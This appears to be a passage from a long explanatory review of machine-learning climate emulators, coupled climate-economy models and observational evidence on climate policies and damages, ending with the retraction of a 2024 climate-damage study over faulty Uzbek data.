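Developers train and test climate emulators on simulations because there are no observations of the future climate. *Score-based generative emulation of impact-relevant Earth system model outputs* (Bouabid, Souza and Ferrari, 2025) describes an emulator that produces monthly maps of temperature, rainfall, humidity and wind for a given level of global warming. It generates each map by starting with random noise and removing it in steps, a technique also used in image generators.

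To train it, the researchers added noise to maps from an Earth system model and had a neural network guess the originals. The best guess follows a simple formula:

best guess = x + σ² × score

Here x is the noisy value and σ² is the variance of the noise. The score is the slope of the logarithm of the probability at x, so it points towards more likely values. Suppose July temperatures in one place follow a bell curve around 20°C with a variance of 1, and the noise has a variance of 3. The noisy values have a variance of 4. For a noisy value of 26°C, the score is (20 − 26) ÷ 4 = −1.5, and the best guess of the original temperature is 26 + 3 × (−1.5) = 21.5°C. To create a new map, the emulator makes many small corrections like this as σ falls towards zero. Different starting noise leads to different maps, much as the weather differs from one July to the next.

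Bouabid and colleagues trained the emulator on a low-emissions pathway, a very high-emissions pathway, and simulations of the past and of a stable pre-industrial climate. They tested it on two pathways with emissions in between. For each region and season, they calculated how far the emulator's values would have to shift to match those of the Earth system model, and divided this by the natural variability. For example, a shift of 0.3°C where temperatures typically vary by 1°C gives 0.3. They regarded anything below 0.5 as a good match, and most results were well below 0.5 for all three Earth system models they emulated.

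The emulator was least accurate for rainfall in places with sharply distinct wet and dry seasons. It also overestimated the most extreme monthly rainfall in many regions. For two of the three Earth system models, it underestimated Arctic warming late in the century. Bouabid and colleagues call it an interpolation algorithm and expect it to have no predictive skill beyond the range of its training data.

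In a real projection, a simple climate model would first have to calculate the global temperature from emissions. Their test skipped this step. The researchers took each month's global average temperature from the Earth system model they were emulating, so the emulator only had to estimate the regional effects of that warming. The global temperature also doesn't indicate what caused the warming, so this emulator would treat a world with 2°C of warming and heavy air pollution the same as one with 2°C of warming and clean air, even though their regional rainfall can differ.

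Another emulator, ArchesClimate-SSP, takes the concentrations of three greenhouse gases, ozone and six types of aerosol (fine particles in the air) as separate inputs. In *Emulating the Forced Response of Climate Models with Generative Machine Learning*, Clyne, Kaltenborn and colleagues (2026) trained it on five future pathways and held back three others. In one of the three held back, SSP5-8.5, CO₂ exceeds the highest level in the training data from about 2081. In another, CO₂ peaks mid-century and then falls.

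Clyne and colleagues conclude that the emulator captures the long-term climate of the unseen pathways, including where it has to extrapolate. This goes further than the result of Bouabid and colleagues, but the evidence for extrapolation is weaker than it looks because the researchers used SSP5-8.5 to choose the emulator's design and settings, even though they left it out of the training data. They kept only the pathway with the mid-century peak out of both the training data and those choices. That pathway tests whether the emulator works when CO₂ falls as well as when it rises, but not whether it can handle higher concentrations than those in its training data.

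### Choosing scenarios to train on

Scenarios are meant to describe plausible futures, in which many things change together. A country that closes its coal plants emits less CO₂ and less sulphur, which forms aerosols that cool the climate. This makes the scenarios useful for planning but poor for training a model to predict each pollutant's effect.

Suppose aerosols cancel a quarter of the warming from greenhouse gases in every training scenario. If the gases cause 2°C of warming, the total is 1.5°C. An emulator could get every training case right by attributing 1.5°C to the gases and nothing to the aerosols. If countries removed the aerosols without cutting greenhouse gases, the true warming would be 2°C, but the emulator would still predict 1.5°C.

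In *Optimal scenario design for climate emulation* (2026), Womack, Bouabid and colleagues used a computer to search for better training scenarios. They started with an arbitrary path of emissions, used a simple climate model to calculate the temperatures, and trained an emulator on the result. They then tested the emulator on a range of other scenarios and calculated how its error would change if they slightly altered the training emissions in each year. They adjusted the emissions to reduce the error and repeated the process, up to a thousand times in one example.

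An emulator trained on a single optimised scenario did better than one trained on six standard pathways. It was also better at separating the effects of individual gases and aerosols, even though it was never trained on a simulation with only one of them. The scenario doesn't have to be realistic, because its purpose is to train the emulator on how the climate responds. It can include abrupt changes of direction and negative emissions.

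The same scenarios also produced better training data than the standard ones when run through the MIT Earth System Model, which is more detailed than the simple climate model but much less detailed than the models used for the IPCC's reports. Nobody has yet shown that the advantage carries over to those more detailed models. If it does, the proposed climate foundation model would need two collections of simulations, one of realistic scenarios from IAMs for the economic half and one of deliberately unrealistic scenarios for the physical half.

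### What happens when CO₂ suddenly quadruples

Climate researchers often test a model by abruptly quadrupling its CO₂, which separates the quick response of the air from the slow response of the ocean. In 2024 this test exposed a serious fault in ACE2-SOM, a version of ACE2 that Clark, Watt-Meyer and colleagues had connected to a simplified ocean (*ACE2-SOM*, 2024).

The emulator was trained on simulations in which the climate had already settled at one, two and four times a recent CO₂ level. It accurately predicted the settled climate at three times that level, including extreme rainfall. When CO₂ rose by 2% a year, the emulator tracked the warming near the surface well but produced sudden jumps in the stratosphere. After CO₂ abruptly quadrupled, its atmosphere reached the fully warmed climate within about 90 days.

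A rough calculation shows why this is impossible. The simplified ocean is a single layer of well-mixed water, which warms according to this formula:

warming = extra heat per square metre ÷ (density × heat capacity × depth)

Quadrupling CO₂ initially adds roughly 8 watts per square metre, or 62 million joules per square metre over 90 days. Water has a density of 1,000 kilograms per cubic metre and a heat capacity of about 4,000 joules per kilogram per degree, so this energy would warm a layer of water 50 metres deep by 62 million ÷ (1,000 × 4,000 × 50), or about 0.3°C. The air above should stay close to the water's temperature, but in ACE2-SOM it warmed by several degrees, so the model did not conserve energy.

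The error arose because high CO₂ came with a warm ocean in every training simulation, so the emulator could use CO₂ as a sign that the air was already warm. ML-IAM's use of missing columns to identify older IAMs is a similar shortcut. A related emulator, trained only on simulations of recent history, failed the opposite test, in which researchers warmed the whole ocean by 4°C and left CO₂ at historical levels. It predicted that the land would cool.

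Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, fixed both faults mainly by changing the training data. They ran nine five-year simulations with a physics-based model, warming the ocean by 1°C a year and choosing a new CO₂ level at random every 30 days. The level followed this formula:

CO₂ = 2ⁿ × central level

The number n ranged from −2 to 2, so CO₂ jumped among levels from a quarter to four times the central level. High CO₂ now occurred with cool oceans as well as warm ones. The new emulator simulated warming at the right speed after an abrupt quadrupling of CO₂. In the test with a 4°C warmer ocean, its temperature map typically differed from the physics-based model's by only 0.22°C. It needed 90 years of training data, less than either of the two earlier emulators.

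The improvement is large, but the new simulations also brought the tests closer to the training data. The simulations included oceans up to 5°C warmer than today's and CO₂ at up to 16 times the recent level. The emulator can handle new combinations within this range, which is what most policy questions require, but the tests don't show that it can extrapolate beyond it.

It also receives no greenhouse gases other than CO₂ and no aerosols, and its developers prescribe the sea ice. It inherits any errors in the physics-based model. In one of four 1,000-year runs, the climate suddenly changed in year 506, and the world then warmed by 1.6°C in about eight years for no physical reason. Clark and colleagues don't yet know why.

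Work on a more realistic ocean is less advanced. SamudrACE couples ACE2 to a full-depth ocean emulator and simulates about 1,500 years a day on one graphics processor. So far it has learned only a stable pre-industrial climate, and Beucler and colleagues list handling changes in CO₂ as the next task.

### Keeping the physical equations

Another way to improve projections is to keep equations for the well-understood physics and use AI for the rest. Clouds are an obvious candidate for AI because they are much smaller than the grid cells of a climate model, so conventional models can only approximate them roughly.

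In *A Decadal Hybrid GCM Simulation Using Deep-Learning-Based Cloud and Convection Parameterization*, Han, Zhang and colleagues replaced those approximations with a neural network inside an otherwise physics-based model. The combined model simulated a decade, and when they made the ocean 4°C warmer, the atmosphere responded much as it did in two conventional versions of the model. The network was not trained on any data from a warmer climate. PNNL announced the result in January 2026 and said that, to the team's knowledge, it was the first success of this kind.

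NeuralGCM, a hybrid model from another group, also performs reasonably well. Chen, Leung and colleagues (2026) found in *Hierarchical testing of a hybrid machine learning-physics global atmosphere model* that its global average response to uniform warming was similar to that of physics-based models.

Hybrid models have an advantage in simulating a warmer climate because their equations enforce conservation of energy, which will still hold. The AI handles only part of the calculation, and today's climate may already contain most of the conditions it will encounter. Beucler and colleagues give the example of snow. A future winter in a cold region may resemble a present-day winter further south, so a network trained on snow from many places may not have to extrapolate.

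This supports Ou and colleagues' suggestion that some experts in their model could contain physical equations. However, these hybrids build the equations into every step of the simulation, which protects them better than having a router average the experts' outputs would. Agreement with conventional models doesn't prove that a projection is right, because those models differ in how much warming they project for a given rise in CO₂.

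### The physical half of the proposed model

Developers could not build the physical half simply by extending Aurora. Its training data included climate simulations, but it learned from them to predict the next six hours. In *GCMagicc v1*, Meinshausen, Meinshausen and colleagues (2026) compared Aurora with other models for studying long droughts. They concluded that Aurora can't run freely for decades, take separate inputs for greenhouse gases and aerosols, or be applied to new emissions scenarios.

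Their own emulator, GCMagicc, is closer to what a link with IAMs requires. The simple climate model MAGICC first converts emissions into global warming and the separate heating effects of greenhouse gases, aerosols and other causes. A machine-learning model trained on 32 Earth system models and ERA5 then produces monthly maps of ten variables, including temperature, rainfall and sunshine. It can do this for new scenarios without retraining if they are within or near the range of the training data. The team has used it to project the effects of countries' current policies and climate pledges. Existing tools can therefore do much of the conversion from an IAM's emissions to regional climate, without a single model that covers everything.

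GCMagicc doesn't yet reproduce slow natural swings in the climate as well as Earth system models do, and the team hasn't tested it on unusual combinations of causes, such as very large changes in aerosols. Meinshausen and colleagues expect machine-learning projections to keep relying on Earth system models for training, which fits the Comment's description of its model as an extension of existing ones.

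The ministry's question about electricity demand in a heatwave would be harder to answer, because it requires hourly temperatures for particular cities. GCMagicc, ArchesClimate-SSP and the emulator by Bouabid and colleagues all work with monthly averages. The ACE emulators use six-hour steps, but on a grid of about 100 kilometres. Developers could add another model to fill in the local detail, then check that model against past heatwaves. They would still need simulations to test its accuracy in heat that no weather station has recorded.

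## Experiments that join climate and human systems in one model

Existing emulators can estimate regional climate from the emissions in an integrated assessment model (IAM), but the resulting heat and rain don't affect the IAM. Ou and colleagues expect better answers from a model in which climate and society affect each other. Modellers have tested this for more than a decade by connecting conventional simulations of the two and comparing runs with and without the connection. More recently, AI developers have combined physical and human data and measured how much this improves predictions.

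### PRIMA, the forerunner

One earlier attempt named in the Comment, the Platform for Regional Integrated Modeling and Analysis (PRIMA), ran at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory from 2010 to 2014 (Kraucunas, 2014, *Integrated Regional Modeling of Energy, Water, and Land*). Leon Clarke, who helped develop PRIMA, co-wrote the Comment.

*Investigating the nexus of climate, energy, water, and land at decision-relevant scales* (Kraucunas, Clarke and colleagues, 2014) describes PRIMA as a set of separate models that exchange data. A regional climate model simulated the United States on a 20-kilometre grid. Other models calculated river flows, crop yields and the energy use of buildings. GCAM-USA, a version of GCAM that treats each state separately, projected energy use, land use and prices.

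This set of models covered much of the Comment's example of extreme heat and electricity. One model calculated how much energy buildings would use in each hour of a changed climate, and another added industry and transport to get the total demand in each utility zone. A third chose sites for new power plants, and a fourth tested whether the grid could meet demand hour by hour. The developers were also linking these models to the river models to see whether power plants would have enough cooling water.

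The Comment calls PRIMA's design rigid, but PRIMA's developers described it as flexible, since users could pick only the models they needed and replace any of them. The developers did want faster substitutes for some models, which supports the Comment's point about computing power. But they also had to reconcile time steps from 15 seconds to several decades, areas from tens of metres to whole river basins, and the vocabularies of different disciplines. Neither faster computers nor AI removes that work, although AI may change how people do it.

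When Kraucunas and colleagues described PRIMA, they had tested most of its models alone or in pairs and were still preparing to demonstrate the full system. One of the finished studies compared current building standards with stricter ones in 12,000 pairs of GCAM-USA runs, which varied population, income, technology, emissions and the climate model. In Michigan, the stricter standards lowered owners' energy costs per unit of floor space in most cases. The study needed only GCAM-USA and climate data for each state, so it is a good argument for linking only the models that a question requires. It doesn't test feedback, however, because changes in buildings had no effect on the climate data.

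### Running an Earth system model and an IAM together

To measure the effect of feedback, researchers run the same scenario twice. In the one-way run, the IAM calculates land use for the whole century and passes it to the Earth system model. In the two-way run, the models exchange results every few years. If a drier climate reduces harvests, for example, the IAM can convert forest to cropland, which changes the climate simulation from then on.

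*Biospheric feedback effects in a synchronously coupled model of Earth and human systems* (Thornton, Calvin and colleagues, 2017) joined GCAM, a model of human systems, to the Community Earth System Model. The simulation ran from 2005 to 2094 on the pathway with 4.5 watts per square metre of extra heating, and the two models exchanged results every five years. By the end, plants grew about 10% more than at the start, mainly because the extra CO₂ acted as a fertiliser. The simulated farms therefore needed less land to produce the same amount of food. Some of the spare land went to forest and some to energy crops, and cheaper bioenergy replaced some coal and gas.

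A newer experiment connects GCAM to E3SM, the US Department of Energy's Earth system model. E3SM's *10 Years in the Making* (2025) describes a decade of work to make GCAM a component of the model on a par with the atmosphere, land and ocean. In *E3SM-GCAM* (2025), Di Vittorio, Sinha and colleagues ran the combined model four times from 2015 to 2100: without feedback, with climate effects on crop yields, with climate effects on the carbon that land can store, and with both. Until 2080, land use in the crop-only run closely matched that in the run with both effects, so crop yields caused most of the change.

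These are the differences that feedback made in the two experiments:

| Result | GCAM with the Community Earth System Model | GCAM with E3SM |
|---|---|---|
| Cropland | 10% less | 5% less in 2075 |
| Crop prices | Rise 12 to 25% less | More than 5% lower in 2100 for rice, soybeans and wheat (median region) |
| Carbon stored on land | 5 to 10 billion tonnes more | 15 billion tonnes less by 2100 |
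| CO₂ emissions | 17% less from fossil fuels by the end of the century | Almost no change |

Feedback reduced cropland and crop prices in both experiments but had opposite effects on carbon, even though both experiments used versions of GCAM and the same level of extra heating. Di Vittorio and colleagues attribute this difference largely to the underlying scenarios. Without feedback, forests expanded by about 10 million square kilometres in the older experiment but by only about 2 million in the newer one, where cropland grew by about 3 million, so the same boost to plant growth acted on very different landscapes. An AI model trained on only one experiment could learn a feedback with the wrong sign for the other.

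Thornton and colleagues did not pass the 17% cut in fossil fuel emissions to the climate simulation. They used the same fossil emissions in both runs to isolate the effect of land use. They expect that passing on the lower emissions would reduce CO₂ in the air and so weaken the fertiliser effect that caused the cut.

The changes in land carbon would barely affect global warming. A tonne of carbon makes 3.67 tonnes of CO₂, so the 15 billion tonnes in the E3SM experiment correspond to 55 billion tonnes of CO₂. At 0.45°C per trillion tonnes, the result is:

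0.055 × 0.45 = 0.025°C

Local effects could be much larger. With feedback, the average temperature late in the century differed by −0.76 to +0.94°C depending on location, and rainfall extremes changed by more than 50% in some areas. But two runs of a climate model always differ somewhat by chance, and Di Vittorio and colleagues made only one run of each type. The differences were statistically significant on a relatively small part of the land, and the researchers say a full evaluation would require many more runs.

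Both experiments also simplify farming. The Community Earth System Model treated crops as grassland, and E3SM had one generic crop. Thornton and colleagues note that the rise in productivity they found contrasts with the results of a comparison of agricultural models that left out CO₂ fertilisation. If heat and drought outweighed the effect of fertilisation, feedback would presumably increase cropland instead of reducing it. The evidence that feedback affects land use is therefore stronger than the evidence for the size or direction of its effect.

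### What slows the coupled models down

At the reported speed, a simulation from 2015 to 2100 takes about two and a half days on a supercomputer. The human component, which includes GCAM and the software that translates data between the models, took up only 6.4 to 7.5% of a run's computing time. If it could respond to changes in land use, a fast emulator of E3SM's atmosphere and land would therefore save far more time than an emulator of GCAM.

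Inconsistent definitions are harder to fix. E3SM starts with 67% more forest than GCAM because the two models classify and map land differently. When feedback led GCAM to add forest, E3SM added about two and a half times as much. Developers of a single trained model would also have to decide what counts as forest.

### The missing link between heat and electricity

The combined E3SM model doesn't yet include the effect of hot weather on air conditioning. The E3SM project lists this as a next step, in which the climate simulation would pass surface temperatures to GCAM's calculations of heating and cooling. The effect of water shortages on power stations is also still to be added. The coupled experiments therefore provide little evidence about the Comment's main example, or about another use that Ou and colleagues suggest, studying how rising demand for cooling may change emissions.

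A rough calculation suggests when this feedback would matter. If extra air conditioning in hotter summers added a billion tonnes of CO₂ a year for fifty years, the total of 50 billion tonnes would cause about 0.02°C of further warming, which would hardly change the demand for cooling. Someone planning a power grid could therefore calculate the climate first and then the electricity demand, without recalculating the climate. But a government with a tight carbon budget would have to account for the 50 billion tonnes.

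Planning for heatwaves requires a detailed link from climate to electricity, but probably not one from electricity back to climate. Land use is different because clearing or planting a forest can change the local climate directly.

### TerraNova: one representation of maps and countries

Rodriguez-Pardo and Tavoni, who co-wrote the Comment, have since built a model that puts physical and human data into one shared representation. They trained the model, *TerraNova* (2026), on 512 mapped variables, such as climate and vegetation, and 512 national indicators, such as life expectancy and the quality of government. The maps come from a collection that also covers energy infrastructure, disasters and conflict, described in *A harmonised dataset for Earth system foundation models* (2026). TerraNova is close to the shared latent space in the Comment's diagram, but it has no mixture of experts and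 was trained on historical records, not IAM scenarios.

Its main innovation concerns the mismatch between maps and borders. Researchers usually average a map over each country to compare it with national statistics, which hides the difference between, say, Milan and the Alps. TerraNova keeps both kinds of data in their original form. One encoder turns a location into a list of 256 numbers, and another does the same for a country, with an extra step to make the lists the same length. Training then moves each country's list closer to the average list for places inside its borders, with more weight on populated places. It does this by reducing the following quantity:

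loss = −ln[eᵃ ÷ (eᵃ + eᵇ + eᶜ + …)]

Here a measures the similarity between a country's list and its own territory's list, and b, c and so on measure the similarity of mismatched pairs. If a is 3, b is 1 and c is 0, the loss is 0.17. If all three are equal, the model can't distinguish the countries and the loss is 1.10.

After this training, TerraNova could identify a country from the average list for its places, choosing correctly among 80 countries in 87.5% of cases. When Rodriguez-Pardo and Tavoni left out this part of the training, a similar test with 22 countries gave results no better than chance, and the model could no longer turn national figures for vegetation into detailed maps. Its error in reproducing the original data hardly changed, at 0.276 in one version and 0.272 in the other, so the link between countries and maps made new tasks possible without making the model more accurate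 at its old ones. Both versions learned from both kinds of data, so this test can't show whether climate data improve predictions about society.

TerraNova did better on environmental variables than on social ones. After brief extra training on environmental variables it had not seen, it reached an average R² of 0.88, compared with 0.77 for the best alternative. For national indicators, the researchers gave it figures for 32 countries and asked it to estimate the rest. It beat the best simple method on only 7 of 31 indicators. That method averages the figures for the known countries, giving nearby ones more weight. When TerraNova forecast national indicators more than about two years ahead, it did worse than a method that simply continues the trend.

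These results are discouraging for the economic half of the proposal, which requires projections decades ahead. The computing requirements are more encouraging. Training took about 327 hours on one graphics processor, and a laptop can adapt the model to a new variable in about a minute if 300 known values are available. Adapting the model this way is the kind of reuse Ou and colleagues hope for, at least for filling gaps in historical data.

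Rodriguez-Pardo and Tavoni state that TerraNova doesn't identify causes, simulate feedback between climate and society, or project policy scenarios, and that using it to do so would be misuse. It learns which conditions occur together in a world shaped by colonialism, wars and trade, none of which it represents directly. Because it has no explicit model of trade or migration, it can't simulate how a failed harvest in one country raises food prices in another.

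### Google's separate models

Google has kept its models separate and combined their outputs. *General Geospatial Inference with a Population Dynamics Foundation Model* (2024) introduced a model of human activity in US counties and postal codes. The model learns from maps, web searches, weather, air quality and how busy places are, and it produces a list of numbers for each area. Another Google model, AlphaEarth Foundations, produces similar lists from satellite images, radar and climate simulations.

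Bell, Aides and colleagues (2025), in *Earth AI*, measured what the two models add to each other. They trained decision trees to predict disaster risk and health in small US areas, using either list alone or both. They then tested the trees in counties kept out of training. The scores are R²:

| Target | Satellite-based model alone | Population model alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster risk, average of 20 measures | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
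| Heatwave risk | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Wildfire risk | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Health, average of 21 measures | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

Combining the models usually helped, though not for wildfires. The gain in disaster risk is weaker evidence than the health results, because the US government's overall risk score already combines expected losses with social vulnerability and resilience, which gives a model with both physical and social data an obvious advantage. Rates of asthma and diabetes are not calculated from satellite images, and for the health results the gain over the population model alone was 0.04.

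Bell and colleagues also tried to predict real events. In forecasts of cholera in the Democratic Republic of Congo, adding weather forecasts improved national predictions by 32.7%, while adding population data reduced regional errors by 5%. Three days before Hurricane Ian struck Florida in 2022, a system that combined storm forecasts, building data and the population model would have predicted damage to 2,575 buildings in the study's dataset, compared with the actual number of 2,496. This result is impressive, but it comes from one storm analysed afterwards, and the researchers don't report how well the system would have done without the population data.

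### A language model that calls the tools

Google's Geospatial Reasoning Agent joins models more loosely, without requiring their data to share a latent space. A language model, Gemini, breaks a question into steps, calls a suitable program or database for each one, and combines the results. When asked which Florida counties with more than 20,000 people would face hurricane-force winds from Hurricane Helene, the agent fetched the storm forecast and the census figures, compared the two maps, and found four counties.

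On 100 factual and analytical questions, the agent scored 0.82 out of 1, compared with 0.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro with only general tools such as web search. On ten questions about crises such as floods and fires, the average scores were 0.87 and 0.38, leaving out one question that Gemini alone couldn't answer for lack of data. These tests measure whether the agent finds and combines information correctly, not whether the forecasts it uses are accurate.

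A newer evaluation, *Google Earth AI Geospatial Reasoning Agent* (2026), measured the effects of tools and planning separately. Access to specialised tools, with instructions for using them, brought the largest improvement, according to the summary on Google Research's *Google Earth AI* page. On open-ended problems, guidance on planning further helped the smaller of two Gemini models, which then matched or beat the larger one. The reliability of such an agent's answers therefore depends on the models it can call. If none of them represents how farmers respond to drought, good planning can't make up for the gap.

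### One trained model or several linked ones

Linked models already include feedback between climate and society, the feature that most distinguishes the Comment's goal from current practice. GCAM and E3SM exchange results without sharing a latent space, and each keeps its own equations. A researcher can switch off one effect, such as the change in crop yields, and see what difference it makes. TerraNova has a shared representation, but researchers can't use it to isolate an effect in this way.

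A trained model can work with incomplete data, estimate a new variable from a few hundred examples, and move between national statistics and detailed maps. PRIMA's developers had to write rules for each such conversion. A trained model might also lose less detail. In an earlier two-way experiment that Thornton and colleagues mention, the climate model passed on only 30-year averages of monthly temperature and rainfall. Those averages would hide two bad years in a row, which may affect a farmer's decisions. But modellers can also fix this by passing on more data, as Thornton and colleagues did.

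Google's researchers combined separate models and had no single model to compare them with, so their results don't show which design is better. Bell and colleagues suggest replacing the separate models with one "meta-Earth model", which they expect to give a more complete picture. They say the main technical obstacle is aligning different scales, much as PRIMA's developers did a decade earlier. Beucler and colleagues add that even a shared foundation model may need separate components for particular processes, such as rainfall, so that developers can impose physical limits on them. The two designs may therefore be rather similar in practice.

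For now, linked models are better for questions about what a policy would cause, and a shared representation is more promising for filling gaps in data. The E3SM experiment suggests a demanding test for either design. Developers could train a single model and a set of linked emulators on coupled runs of several scenarios, then compare how well they predict the effect of feedback on cropland and land carbon in a new scenario. This would require many more runs than the existing four. Accuracy on total cropland wouldn't be enough, since a model could get the total nearly right and still miss a 5% change.

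## What observed data show about climate damage and climate policy

Coupled runs of GCAM and E3SM estimate how simulated farms and forests respond to a changing climate. To advise a government, the proposed climate foundation model would also need real-world evidence of the damage warming does and what policies achieve. Researchers have some, but nearly all of it is estimated by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the warming or the policy, which nobody can observe.

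### Why nobody can observe a policy's effect

Suppose a country's factories emit 100 million tonnes of CO₂ a year when the government introduces a carbon tax, and 80 million five years later. The tax may not have caused the whole drop, because some old factories might have closed anyway. Economists therefore use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the country with similar ones that didn't have the tax. If emissions in those countries fell by 10% over the same period, its factories would probably have emitted 90 million tonnes without the tax, so the estimated effect of the tax is a cut of 10 million tonnes a year.

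No measurement can confirm the 90 million figure. If the comparison countries were in a recession, their emissions fell unusually fast, and the method understates the tax's effect. Ou and colleagues raise this "ground truth" problem. A policy model would have to learn from estimates like the 10 million tonnes, which change with the choice of comparison countries.

### A search for large drops in emissions

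The Comment cites one large attempt to produce such estimates. *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions* (Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues, 2024) examined about 1,500 policies that 41 countries adopted or tightened between 1998 and 2022. These countries accounted for 81% of global emissions in 2019.

This team looked for large drops in emissions before looking at policies, whereas most evaluations start with a known policy and look for its effect. They modelled each country's emissions from buildings, electricity, industry and transport using economic output, population, weather and the country's own trend, with other countries as a control group. A machine-learning method then searched every country and year for a "break", a large drop that these factors could not explain. The researchers then checked which policies each country had introduced around the time of each break.

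They found 69 breaks and matched 63 of them to at least one policy. The average drop in emissions was 19%, and the total reduction was between 0.6 and 1.8 billion tonnes of CO₂. About 70% of the matched breaks coincided with two or more policies. In the buildings sector, bans and phase-outs were associated with an average drop of about 32% when combined with other policies, but only 13% when used alone. Taxes were the main exception, since they were about as effective alone as in combination with other policies.

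Britain is a good example of a policy mix. Emissions from its power sector dropped sharply in 2015 and again in 2016, after the government set a minimum carbon price for power producers in 2013. Earlier studies attributed most of the reduction to this price. But Stechemesser and colleagues list six other measures from the period, including stricter air pollution standards, auctions for renewable power and an announcement that coal plants would close. They can't tell whether one policy caused most of the reduction or whether some weakened the others.

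The 63 matches out of 69 breaks are also weaker evidence than they appear. The database contains about nine policies for each sector of each country over 25 years. If these policies fell in random years, and a match required a policy within two years of the break on either side, each policy would have an 80% chance of missing that five-year window. The chance that all nine missed it would be 0.8⁹, or 13%, so chance alone would match 87% of the breaks, compared with the 91% that the team found. About 65% of the matched breaks would have two or more policies, compared with the actual 70%.

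This is only a rough guide, because some countries have far more policies than others. Timing alone also can't establish that the policies caused the drops. The drops themselves are more credible, because the team found drops of very similar size with a second statistical method.

### Smaller policies and newer evaluations

The search could find only large effects, with a minimum size between 4.5 and 13%. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to analysis of 1,500 climate policies*, the energy economist Michael Grubb called the study the most sophisticated to date but said it missed thousands of smaller efforts and their cumulative impact. If a country adopts one measure a year and each cuts emissions by 1%, emissions will be 18% lower after twenty years, but no single year will stand out. The lack of a break is therefore poor evidence that a policy failed. INET Oxford's *Our climate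 policy explorer shows which climate policies have succeeded* reports no large drops in Britain outside the electricity sector, but smaller policies may still have reduced emissions there.

A broader 2026 study found a much larger total. It covered more than 3,900 policies in 43 economies and found that countries with stricter policies cut the carbon intensity of their economies faster, according to the Environmental Change Institute's *Climate policies are cutting carbon, new ECI co-led study shows*. Scientific Frontline's *Climate policies are cutting carbon, new study shows* (2026) reports that the world avoided more than 3 billion tonnes of CO₂ in 2022 alone, compared with a scenario without climate policies. This total is less certain in one respect, because countries where clean energy is already growing may find it easier to pass strict laws, and some of the decline would then have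 happened anyway.

The two studies also differ on policy mixes. The newer one found faster progress in countries that specialise in certain types of policy, whereas Stechemesser and colleagues favour combinations. Both could be right, since the newer study measured gradual change and the other measured sudden drops. But an AI model trained on their conclusions would have no simple rule to learn about which mix works best.

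*The effects of climate policies on emissions*, a review published by the OECD, covers about 450 estimates from 187 studies of past policies, which gives an idea of how much evidence exists in total. The median effect was a cut in emissions of about 5% a year compared with having no policy, with large differences between studies. These estimates are enough to show that climate policies usually work, but they are very few examples for learning how each type of policy works in each sector and country, especially compared with Aurora's training data.

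### The policies missing from scenario data

IAM scenarios are far more plentiful than observed data, but they contain little information about policy. The OECD database that Stechemesser and colleagues used distinguishes 48 types of climate policy, whereas ML-IAM's only explicit policy input is the carbon price.

Someone using ML-IAM to study Britain's policies could therefore enter the carbon price but not the coal closures or the renewable auctions. These omissions could also distort what the program learns about carbon prices. If a scenario includes a coal ban that the database doesn't record, coal use falls to zero at a low carbon price, and the program might attribute the fall to the price.

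This is a particular problem for developing countries. About 13% of the policies in their electricity sectors involved carbon pricing, but Stechemesser and colleagues found no large drop in emissions linked to those policies. The OECD's *What works?* (2025) attributes this partly to prices that were too low. Of the successful policies in this group, 67% were subsidies and 33% were regulation, but these percentages probably represent only three cases. That is too few to conclude that carbon pricing can't work there, but it gives little support to a model in which a carbon price is the only option.

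Even a complete list of policies would not show whether governments can pass them and keep them in force. The Comment cites a 2021 article in *Nature* by Peng and colleagues, who argued that IAMs need to represent politics better. For example, an IAM might identify a carbon price of $100 a tonne as the cheapest way to meet a target. But if voters elect a government that repeals it after three years, a more expensive but popular subsidy could cut emissions further. A model trained on IAM scenarios could not learn how political support changes a policy's effect on emissions.

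Shin and colleagues hope that machine learning will eventually draw on real observations instead of imitating IAMs. They consider the historical data too limited for now, since the records typically run from 1990 to 2020. At the five-year intervals used in ML-IAM, this gives seven values per country for each variable.

### How economists estimate climate damage

Damage estimates have the same comparison problem. Science Media Center Germany's *Was kostet der Klimawandel?* (2026) explains that researchers have to estimate how the economy would have developed without climate change, not just add up the losses from individual floods and droughts. They also have to account for benefits, such as lower heating bills, and for local losses that are gains elsewhere, as when tourists choose a cooler country.

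A common method relies on the fact that some years are warmer than others by chance. Economists collect many years of data for many places and fit an equation such as this one:

growth = usual growth + b × (temperature − usual temperature) + other influences

If a region's economy usually grows by 3% a year but by only 2% when the year is 1°C warmer than usual, b is −1 percentage point per degree.

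To project future damage, economists also need to know how long the effect lasts. Suppose the region becomes 1°C warmer permanently. If it loses one percentage point of growth in the first year and then grows normally, its income stays about 1% lower than it would have been. If it instead grows by 2% rather than 3% every year, its income is 22% lower after 26 years. The same observation can therefore imply a small loss or a large one, depending on how long economists assume the effect lasts, which is hard to check with a few decades of data.

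Kotz, Levermann and Wenz (2024), in *The economic commitment of climate change*, tried to estimate this duration using 40 years of records from more than 1,600 regions. They included daily temperature swings and rainfall as well as annual averages. They concluded that the world was committed to a 19% loss of income within 26 years, regardless of future emissions. Under high emissions, they projected a loss of about 62% in 2100, roughly three times earlier estimates.

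The World Bank and the US government used the study's analysis and data for financial planning, according to the Daily Herald's *This climate study made a big error*. But *Nature* published two critiques in August 2025, and the authors retracted the paper on 3 December. The retraction notice, quoted by Retraction Watch (2025), describes the necessary changes as "too substantial for a correction".

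### How one country changed the result

Tom Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang found the main error by removing one country at a time and repeating the analysis. Most removals barely changed the result, but without Uzbekistan the projected loss fell from 19% to 6% for 2050 and from 62% to 23% for 2100.

In the dataset, Uzbekistan's economy shrank by almost 90% in 2000, and some of its regions grew by more than 90% in 2010. According to World Bank figures, the country's actual growth over the past 40 years ranged from −0.2% to 7.7%. PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025), from the Potsdam institute where the authors work, traces the error to the data for 1995 to 1999. These were converted using market exchange rates instead of rates adjusted for local prices, which created a false jump when the data source changed in 2000.

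An invented example shows how a few wrong entries can matter so much. Suppose a dataset has 100 records from years 0.5°C cooler than usual and 100 from years 0.5°C warmer, and growth is 3% in all of them, so temperature has no effect. If one warm year's growth is wrongly recorded as −90%, average growth in the warm years falls to (99 × 3 − 90) ÷ 100 = 2.07%. In the fitted equation, each degree of warming then reduces growth by 0.93 percentage points.

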